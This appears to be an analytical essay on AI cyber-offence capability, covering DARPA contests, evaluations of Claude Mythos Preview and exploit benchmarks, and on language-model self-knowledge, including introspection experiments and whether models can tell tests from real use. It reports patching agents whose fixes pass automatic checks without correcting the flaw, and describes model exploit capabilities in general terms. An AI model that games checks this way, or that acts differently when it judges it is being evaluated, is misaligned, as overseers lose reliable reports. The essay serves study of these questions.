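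In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, which Dark Reading calls the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven systems competed without human help. Each had to find and repair flaws in the software it was given, and try to exploit flaws in its rivals' software, according to Musca's *DARPA’s Cyber Grand Challenge*. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. It led for most of the contest, but crashed more than halfway through. Its maker, ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, received $2 million, according to Tkacik's *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge*.

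A machine can repair many such flaws without information about what the program is for. It can add a check just before the dangerous operation, then confirm that the crash is gone and that the program still responds correctly to ordinary requests. Mayhem needed neither language nor a model of the world to do this. It tested guesses very quickly and analysed code mechanically, but it couldn't read a programmer's comments or deceive anyone.

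The contest suited narrow systems for the same reasons that chess does. The possible inputs were strings of bytes, a crash gave a clear signal, and a computer could make as many attempts as time allowed. DARPA had also simplified the programs, and *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by a team in a later DARPA contest, describes the computer architecture as contrived. Mayhem also found flaws in real software, though it worked only on programs for Linux systems. Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* reports that Mayhem found a flaw in an aircraft's software within minutes, and that the manufacturer then fixed it.

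### What language models added

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested entrants on real open-source programs and let them use language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in programs including a tool for inspecting network traffic and a library for reading PDF files.

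Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs under good conditions to find out how much the language models had contributed. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs required inputs in stricter formats.

Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. A model could read the source code, work out what a valid file looked like and write a short program to produce one. It could also work out which input would still trigger a flaw after the software being tested had converted it from one form to another. Fifteen of these 22 flaws were in tasks where the system was given a recent change to the code, which indicated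 roughly where to look. The models still failed where the input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because their small errors accumulated.

The best systems combined the two methods. A language model read the code, guessed what the programmer had overlooked, and suggested inputs based on that guess. A fuzzer then tested huge numbers of variations on those inputs, so even a failed suggestion could give it a better place to start.

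Repairing real programs was harder than the 2016 contest suggested. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two general patching agents based on language models, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. A good repair depends on what the program is supposed to do, which crash detectors don't measure.

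The final scores are a poor guide to hacking skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Still, the finalists had real skill, since together they also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted in the software.

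### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. Carlini and colleagues tested it for the company by putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asking the model, in a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it had either a working demonstration or nothing to report.

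One of the flaws it found was a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. People had fuzzed FFmpeg for years, but this flaw was found by reading the code and guessing what could go wrong. The code numbers the pieces of each picture and uses one large number to mean "no piece here". Ordinary videos never have nearly enough pieces to reach that number, so a fuzzer that alters ordinary videos is very unlikely to reach it either. Someone who reads the code and asks what would happen if the count got that high can see the problem at once.

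The best-known comparison, by Carlini and colleagues, tested how often AI models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. The target was a stripped-down copy of that part of the browser, without the barrier that normally stops a compromised page from reaching the rest of the computer. The result therefore measures success at one difficult stage of a browser attack, not at a complete break-in to Firefox.

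The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on challenges in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any challenge at that level before April 2025.

These challenges mostly test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. If the three successful attempts each completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus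 4.6's average.

No one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but that the test can't show how it would do against well-defended ones. The test also included no employees to deceive, so success in it is not evidence of skill at deceiving people.

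AISI later received a newer version of the model. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself because there were so few attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one could still finish at least three more attempts than the earlier one about one time in eight.

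### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models is much larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Carlini and colleagues ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause, from a simple crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, somewhat more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, which caused at most about 275. But Mythos Preview gained complete control ten times, while Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 only once and never went higher.

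*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on two tests that university researchers designed. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, and gives the model the official fix as a clue. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. With the standard set-up, only Mythos Preview went on to run code of its own choosing, which it did for 21 of the 41. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with the main defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but ExploitBench's designers checked the results.

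A model can therefore be good at finding flaws and nearly hopeless at exploiting them. This isn't enough to show that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. As with the patient H.M., one ability may simply be harder than the other, and nobody has described a model that is good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches a similar conclusion. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

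Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

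Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Its skill at exploitation would explain both, since building a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Two accounts of where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They say that general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy produced them and also made the model better at repairing flaws.

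A rival account, not based on inside information, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the model on security tasks. Hacking suits RL very well because there is an enormous supply of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. A company that already trains models to write and test code would have most of the tools it needed, and could reuse its safety tests for hacking as practice tasks. The main evidence is that the model's gains were very large in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other subjects, since sudden improvement in one area usually comes from training aimed at that area.

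Both accounts assume that the model had already learned a great deal about security from text. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published instructions, so they put more weight on previously unknown flaws. The accounts differ on how the model learned to use this knowledge. RL on maths has improved models' programming, and practice at a simple number game has improved their science, so it is quite possible that practice at ordinary programming improved Mythos Preview's hacking. This would also be fairly near transfer, since many hacking skills are also programming skills.

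The uneven profile is weaker evidence for direct training than it looks, because an exploit has many steps and all of them have to work. Suppose an exploit takes 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts (0.8²⁰), while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 36%. A 15-point improvement in general reliability would then look like a sudden leap in hacking, even though a test of single steps would show only a modest gain. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but the same reasoning explains how a model could go from almost never succeeding to succeeding often without any special training.

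The argument doesn't show that this is what happened. It would apply to any long task with no credit for partial success, so Mythos Preview should also have made sudden leaps in long tasks outside computing.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's statement rules out. Programmers routinely fix security flaws, so a large collection of programming tasks would probably include some that involve finding them. A company could train a model on such a collection and truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. The two accounts may therefore differ mainly in how many of the practice tasks involved security.

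### What other models suggest

OpenAI has stated openly that it trained one of its models on security. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the company's first to be trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. The announcement includes these scores, in percentages:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security challenges | 67.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
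| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 37.9 | 38.2 | 64.7 |

Even though OpenAI confirmed that it trained the model to identify flaws, the scores can't show how much of the security gain came from that training. The security score rose by ten points while the software engineering score barely moved, which is consistent with direct training. But two other scores rose by even more, and a model that is better at operating a computer should also be better at security challenges. The security gain was also much smaller than Mythos Preview's increase in exploits, although OpenAI says nothing about training its model to exploit flaws.

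The middle column is slight evidence against the claim that getting better at programming also makes a model better at hacking. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI specialised further for programming, did no better than GPT-5.2 on the security challenges. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports that general improvements in the company's models had carried over to security. GPT-5.2-Codex also scored hardly higher than GPT-5.2 on software engineering, so there may have been little improvement to carry over.

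GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and reached a similar level in AISI's first tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* interprets AISI as saying that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a more careful claim from AISI, that further gains could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product. General progress would explain why two companies reached the same level at almost the same time, but it would be explained equally well if both had started training on security, as OpenAI had a few months earlier.

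The long-term trend doesn't show which account is right either. AISI reports that the best models went from doing apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. The two skills have improved together, but later models are better at nearly everything, which is the same problem that release dates cause for the general factor.

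Anthropic says that while training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking abilities without reducing its other abilities. It released the model about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. The Decoder describes big gains in programming over Opus 4.6, and the score for answering questions about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. If the reduction worked, hacking skill is at least partly separable from programming skill.

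There are signs that the attempt to hold Opus 4.7 back worked only in part. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on flaws in 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the harder flaws, so it could still do something that Opus 4.6 could not. Anthropic hasn't said how well Opus 4.7 would have done without the attempt to hold it back, which we would need to know to judge how much the attempt reduced its ability.

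### Small and specialised models

If direct training matters most, a small model trained on security should come close to a much larger general one. The AI Cyber Challenge offers a little evidence. Only one of the seven finalists used a fine-tuned language model, and only to pick out the code that another model needed to see when writing a repair. The teams spent about 94% of their language-model budgets on general models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, used mid-range models rather than the most powerful ones, and had its own experts break the work into small steps. Dividing the work well can apparently make up for some lack of ability in the model, but the contest didn't test whether specialised training can do the same.

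Epoch AI mentions a claim by AISLE, a security company, that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This supports the view that weaker models could already find flaws. But recognising a flaw after someone else has found it is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws, which the claim doesn't cover. The claim also doesn't show how much training on security would improve the small models.

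### What would settle the question

Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how many of its RL tasks required the model to find or exploit a flaw. Test scores from different points in training would help almost as much. If hacking and programming scores rose together throughout, that would favour the by-product account. If hacking scores jumped during one stage while programming scores stayed flat, that would suggest training aimed at security.

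Outsiders have seen two such points. Epoch AI explains that some of the early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Since both are versions of the same model, much of the improvement probably came late in training, after the bulk of pretraining. That fits the idea that RL was responsible, and is evidence against a larger model or more text being the whole explanation. It doesn't show whether the RL tasks were about security.

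Researchers could also run the experiment on an open model. They would train one copy by RL on ordinary programming tasks, with anything about security removed, and another on the same number of security tasks, then test both on exploiting flaws discovered after training ended. If the programming copy improved nearly as much as the security copy, hacking skill would be largely a by-product of programming skill, at least in a model of that size. They should also test both copies on programming, because if the security copy had become no better at writing software, that would show that training can improve hacking skill without improving programming skill.

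## What self-knowledge consists of, and whether it grows with ability

The hacking tests measured what models could do to other computers and included no questions about the models themselves. Self-knowledge is accurate information that a system has about itself and can use. There are at least five kinds, and a system may have one without the others.

| Kind of self-knowledge | A question that tests it |
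|---|---|
| What the system is | Do you have a body? |
| What it can do | Will you solve this problem? |
| How it behaves | Would adding this sentence change your answer? |
| What internal state it is in | Is a concept active in your network that the text doesn't explain? |
| What situation it is in | Is this a test or a request from a customer? |

A language model could get such information from four places. Pretraining text describes what language models are and what they tend to get wrong, but it can only describe earlier models, because it is collected before the new model exists. In later training, developers can teach a model its name and maker, and practice on scored tasks might also teach it which kinds of task it usually fails. The prompt may contain cues, such as a company's instructions or the date. Finally, a model might have access to its own internal activity, meaning the numbers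 its network computes as it processes a text.

A model's description of itself counts as introspection only if the model produces it by accessing its own internal workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to. The model didn't inspect its own design to produce that description.

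A model can learn what it is entirely from text and training. It has to work out from the prompt what situation it is in, such as whether it is being tested, because its weights are the same in a test as in ordinary use. It also can't learn from training which concepts are active in its network at this moment. For that, it would need either to access its internal states or to make a good guess from what it has just written.

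### How people judge their own performance

Psychologists have mostly studied how well people know what they can do. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, such as which of two patches is brighter, and then rates their confidence in the answer.

Confidence ratings can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is calibration. Ratings are well calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. Suppose a student answers five questions, and rates the three right answers at 95%, 90% and 80% and the two wrong ones at 85% and 70%. The average rating is 84%, but only 60% of the answers are right, so the student is overconfident by 24 points.

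Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the share of all possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher rating. Here that is five pairs out of six, or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If we subtract 24 points from each of the student's ratings, the average becomes correct and the AUROC stays at 0.83. A student who rated every answer at 60% would also have the right average, but an AUROC of only 0.5. An outsider can easily correct overconfidence but can't repair poor discrimination, because the ratings don't contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

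If judging oneself were a single ability, people who are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in one task should also be good at it in others. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* tested this in 473 people across two tasks. Their overall confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong correlated at only 0.16. This ability is partly a product of skill, since people who are guessing can't tell which answers they got right by luck. Adjusting for performance lowered the correlation to 0.09. Confidence therefore seems to carry over between tasks much more than the ability to judge one's own answers, although, according to the paper, the confidence measure may simply be less noisy.

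Other studies have found stronger links. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.59. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people's metacognitive performance on two visual tasks was strongly correlated, even though their performance on the tasks themselves was not.

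*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier studies found no significant correlation between people's metacognitive abilities in different domains, but notes that the samples may have been too small to show one. If the true correlation is 0.16, a study of 40 people will detect it only about one time in six, and it takes about 300 people to detect it four times in five. A weak general ability therefore seems more likely than none. Brain scans also suggest a mixture of general and specialised processes. The review *Metacognition* describes an analysis of 47 imaging studies, which found that some brain areas are involved in confidence about both decisions and memories, and others in only one.

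Self-knowledge may not grow with skill, though many people assume it does. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, those who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. One explanation, called the dual burden, is that the lack of skill that makes them fail also prevents them from noticing that they have failed. But the effect can appear even if nobody has any idea how they did. If everybody guesses that they scored 60%, those who scored 30% overestimate themselves by 30 points and those who scored 90% underestimate themselves by 30.

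*Skill and self-knowledge* presents its results as an empirical refutation of the dual-burden account. In the study of memory and learning, the quality of people's self-judgements was also almost unrelated to their performance, with correlations of −0.03 and 0.06. The sample was too small to rule out a true correlation of 0.2 in either case, but there is no sign of a strong link.

### Predicting success before trying

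For language models, a more useful test is whether they can predict success before they start. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 programming tasks. For each task, a model estimated its probability of success and attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

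Every model overestimated its success rate. Most discriminated between their successes and failures better than chance, but newer and larger Llama and GPT models generally did so no better than older and smaller ones. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better discrimination, but they started from a low level, and most still discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

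The comparison may be slightly unfair to strong models, because their remaining failures may come from small slips that are difficult to foresee, while weak models fail at many tasks that are obviously hard. Even so, the results show that a model can become much better at programming without becoming better at predicting which programs it will get right.

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and they told it the result of every contract it accepted. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer on average, while one that accepted everything would break even.

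GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money, although it got no better at telling which ones it would complete. This is possible because an overconfident model can have some of that ability but not use it, accepting even the contracts it is least confident about. Suppose a model would succeed at 65% of the half it is most confident about, and at 35% of the rest. It breaks even if it accepts everything, but if it accepts only the better half, it earns 30 cents per accepted contract, or 15 cents per offer. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, including older ones.

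In a third experiment, ten models fixed bugs in real software, which takes many steps, and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, even though they were learning more about the task. Overconfidence fell substantially only in GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

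People might not do much better on such tasks. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they cite a study of trivia questions and drawings in which models discriminated about as well as people or better. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they warn that calibration could improve quickly in later models.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that knows how it behaves should be able to tell when a change to a question would change its answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a school arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered correctly with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. But when they asked whether the addition would change the answer, both models predicted it wouldn't.

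Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question like this one. They compared each model's predictions with those of a simple rule based on how the model usually behaves, regardless of the particular example. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, so it gets credit only for doing better than that. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by 0.147 on average. More capable models did not always do better. In predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, some small and mid-sized models beat the rule by more than several of the strongest models did.

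Zeng and colleagues treat 1 as the highest possible score, which makes the models look worse than they are. In the example above, the rule is already right 95% of the time, so even perfect self-knowledge would add only 0.05. By a rough calculation from their scoring rules, no model could average more than about 0.54 across the nine kinds of question. The limit is lower still for models whose behaviour varies little. If misleading statements rarely change a model's answers, for example, there are few changes on which to test its predictions. This may be one reason some strong models ranked low.

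Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would use one of a list of built-in functions, because the standard solution uses one. It did so in only one of five attempts. Another prompt contained a jigsaw problem and an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer more than removing any other part of the prompt, but it had ignored the instruction in all five attempts.

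Zeng and colleagues picked these cases as examples of failure, so the cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. But both predictions would have been reasonable if they had been about a typical programmer or an obedient assistant. The model seems to have predicted its own behaviour from general knowledge, much as it would have predicted somebody else's.

Models can learn to predict their own behaviour better. Zeng and colleagues trained three open models with reinforcement learning, rewarding predictions that matched each model's own recorded behaviour. All three improved overall, and training on one kind of question often helped with others.

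If the models had improved by introspection, each should predict its own behaviour better than another model does. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B predict each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, so much of what the models learned was apparently how language models in general behave. But when the researchers paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, the models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on one kind of question.

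### Describing habits learned in training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular habits, such as taking risky gambles or writing insecure code. The training examples never described the habit, but the models could often describe it afterwards. This looks like self-knowledge, although a model might also get such a description partly right through common sense.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained open models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. They randomly set how much each character cared about each of five features, so common sense can't reveal the habits the models learned. For example, a character choosing a washing machine might give noise a weight of −2 and price a weight of −1. With both features on a scale from 0 to 1, a quiet, expensive machine (noise 0.2, price 0.9) scores −1.3 and a loud,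 cheap one (noise 0.7, price 0.1) scores −1.5, so the character would prefer the quiet one.

The training data contained only the choices, not the values behind them. The researchers later asked each model, in a separate conversation, to state the values it would use for a character, and compared its answers with the values implied by its actual choices.

Qwen3 models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, eventually learned to make choices whose implied values correlated with the intended ones at about 0.9. But only the largest model showed signs of learning to describe those values, and two of the smaller ones gave descriptions that were worse than chance. In a separate run with the 32-billion-weight model, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82 early in training, but its descriptions correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in training,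 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

A network processes text in a series of layers, and the later version appeared to store the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can put a preference into words only if it is available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-weight model that had described its preferences badly. Its descriptions became much more accurate.

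The early version of the large model contained the information that guided its choices, but could not use it to answer questions about them. This shows that a system can have a skill without being able to describe what it does. The setting is artificial, though, and describing how one would choose for a fictional character is not quite the same as describing one's own habits.

### Access to internal states

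An accurate self-report isn't necessarily introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. Anyone else could have learned the same thing in the same way. Song and colleagues call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

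The test was whether models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had earlier counted a correct report as introspection. Song and colleagues asked four models to write a factual or a crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it.

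However, temperature is a poor target for introspection because the network never receives the setting as an input. Separate software applies it when picking the next word, after the network has calculated its probabilities. The experiment shows that a model can produce a plausible self-report just by reading its own output, but it can't show whether models have access to what happens inside them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that Felix Binder and others had found evidence of such access in larger, fine-tuned models.

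Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied internal access more directly by changing the activity inside a model. To find a pattern that represents a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while the model processed and answered the question. The text of the question was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether a pattern had been added.

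An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because the injection might have made the model write "dust" first and only then conclude that something was unusual. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its actual false-alarm rate is very probably below 3%. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they merely biased it towards "yes".

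The model still usually failed. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Strong injections made its answers incoherent. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just two of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the concept. The model also described what the injected thoughts felt like, but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected and named them, and thinks it may have made up the rest.

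In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the activity that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It had apparently used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to write "bread", which is a form of internal access, though the injection could mislead the model.

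Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models Lindsey tested, did best overall. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it sounds, because Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, and capability was not strongly related to success at detecting injections among the other seven models.

How a developer trains a model after pretraining may matter more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, including Google's Gemma3-27B. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The finished model gave no false alarms and detected about 11% of injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 64% and false alarms to 7%. Training a model to deny having thoughts seems to have hidden much of the ability, so a low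 score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks it.

The researchers also tested a model called OLMo at several stages of its training. It couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials after pretraining or after fine-tuning on example answers. It gained this ability only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Preference data on any single subject produced some of this ability, so the model didn't need to be trained on introspection to develop it.

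Inside Gemma, some features respond to unusual activity and suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no". Largely separate machinery in later layers names the injected concept, so a model may detect an injection but fail to identify the concept. The detection mechanism depends on the model's internal state, and an outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't have known about the injection. But an engineer with access to the network might detect it with as little computation, in which case the mechanism would not meet Song and colleagues' definition of introspection. The mechanism also doesn't show that models can explain the reasons for their ordinary decisions, which is what people usually want from introspection.

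### What a model is and where it is

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including knowledge of what they are and of their present situation. In one question about what it is, a model has to choose the better plan for persuading someone, either writing thoughtful replies to their messages or relying on its charm, wit and beauty. A model that knows it has no body should choose the replies. In questions about its situation, the model reads a text and judges, for example, whether its answer is likely to be part of an evaluation of its abilities.

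More advanced models tended to do better on the benchmark as a whole, where total scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Models with higher totals also tended to score higher on both of these abilities. The average score for knowing what they are was only about 62% higher than guessing would give, so models could still make many mistakes.

Two other abilities tended to get worse as total scores rose. One was giving consistent answers to personal questions, such as which ice cream flavour the model likes best. That decline is not a loss of self-knowledge, since a language model has never eaten ice cream. The other ability was listing which facts the model had used to solve a problem. Its decline is more troubling, because an accurate list would be a useful report of the model's own reasoning.

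Li and colleagues also report that even the weakest of three groups of people scored about 50% higher than the median model on self-awareness. Much of this gap may come from the test's design. They left two of the four self-awareness tasks out of the human comparison because the tasks didn't suit people, and set the human score at 100% on a third, recognising one's own writing.

A more capable model should be better at noticing that a prompt looks like an exam question, because this is much like any other reading task. But if a test and a real request use exactly the same prompt, no model, however capable, can tell them apart from the text alone.

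### Which kinds grow with ability

A model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation probably grows with general ability, because a model that reads better learns more from training text and prompts. The evidence for this comes mostly from one benchmark. Knowing more about language models in general helps a model predict its own behaviour, but the strongest models aren't reliably the best at it. Only the larger models could describe habits they had been trained into, and they became able to do so well after they acquired the habits.

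Models' knowledge of what they can do improved with ability in only one of the three model families that Barkan and colleagues tested. It is least certain whether models' access to their internal states grows with ability. The most capable Claude models were best at detecting injected concepts, but the type of training clearly also matters. How readily a model reports a detection can also obscure how much access it has.

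Ordinary training does little to reward a model for assessing itself accurately. In RL on maths or programming, a correct answer usually earns the same reward whether or not the model could have predicted it would be correct. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded accurate self-prediction directly, the models got better at it. A developer who wants a model to assess its own limits accurately may therefore have to train for that separately.

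## Whether a system skilled at hacking would understand itself

The simplest argument that a great hacking system would probably understand itself is that great skill at hacking is a sign of high general ability, and systems with high general ability know more about themselves. Both premises have some support among language models, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and stronger models tend to know more about what they are. But these are only correlations. Even if hacking skill and self-knowledge each correlate positively with general ability, they may not correlate positively with each other.

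### Why correlations do not chain

A decathlete's total score can correlate positively with results in both the shot put and the 1,500 metres, even if those two results correlate negatively with each other. They could correlate negatively because extra body weight helps in the shot put but is a disadvantage in the 1,500 metres.

Suppose that, across some group of models, general ability correlates at 0.8 with hacking skill and at 0.3 with self-knowledge. A figure of 0.8 is realistic for a benchmark and a general index. The 0.3 is only a guess, since researchers have no agreed single score for self-knowledge. If every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, we can write:

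hacking skill = 0.8 × general ability + 0.6 × X

self-knowledge = 0.3 × general ability + 0.95 × Y

X stands for everything else that affects hacking skill, such as practice on security tasks. Y stands for everything else that affects self-knowledge, such as training in judging one's own answers. The correlation between hacking skill and self-knowledge is then

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 × r = 0.24 + 0.57r

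where r is the correlation between X and Y.

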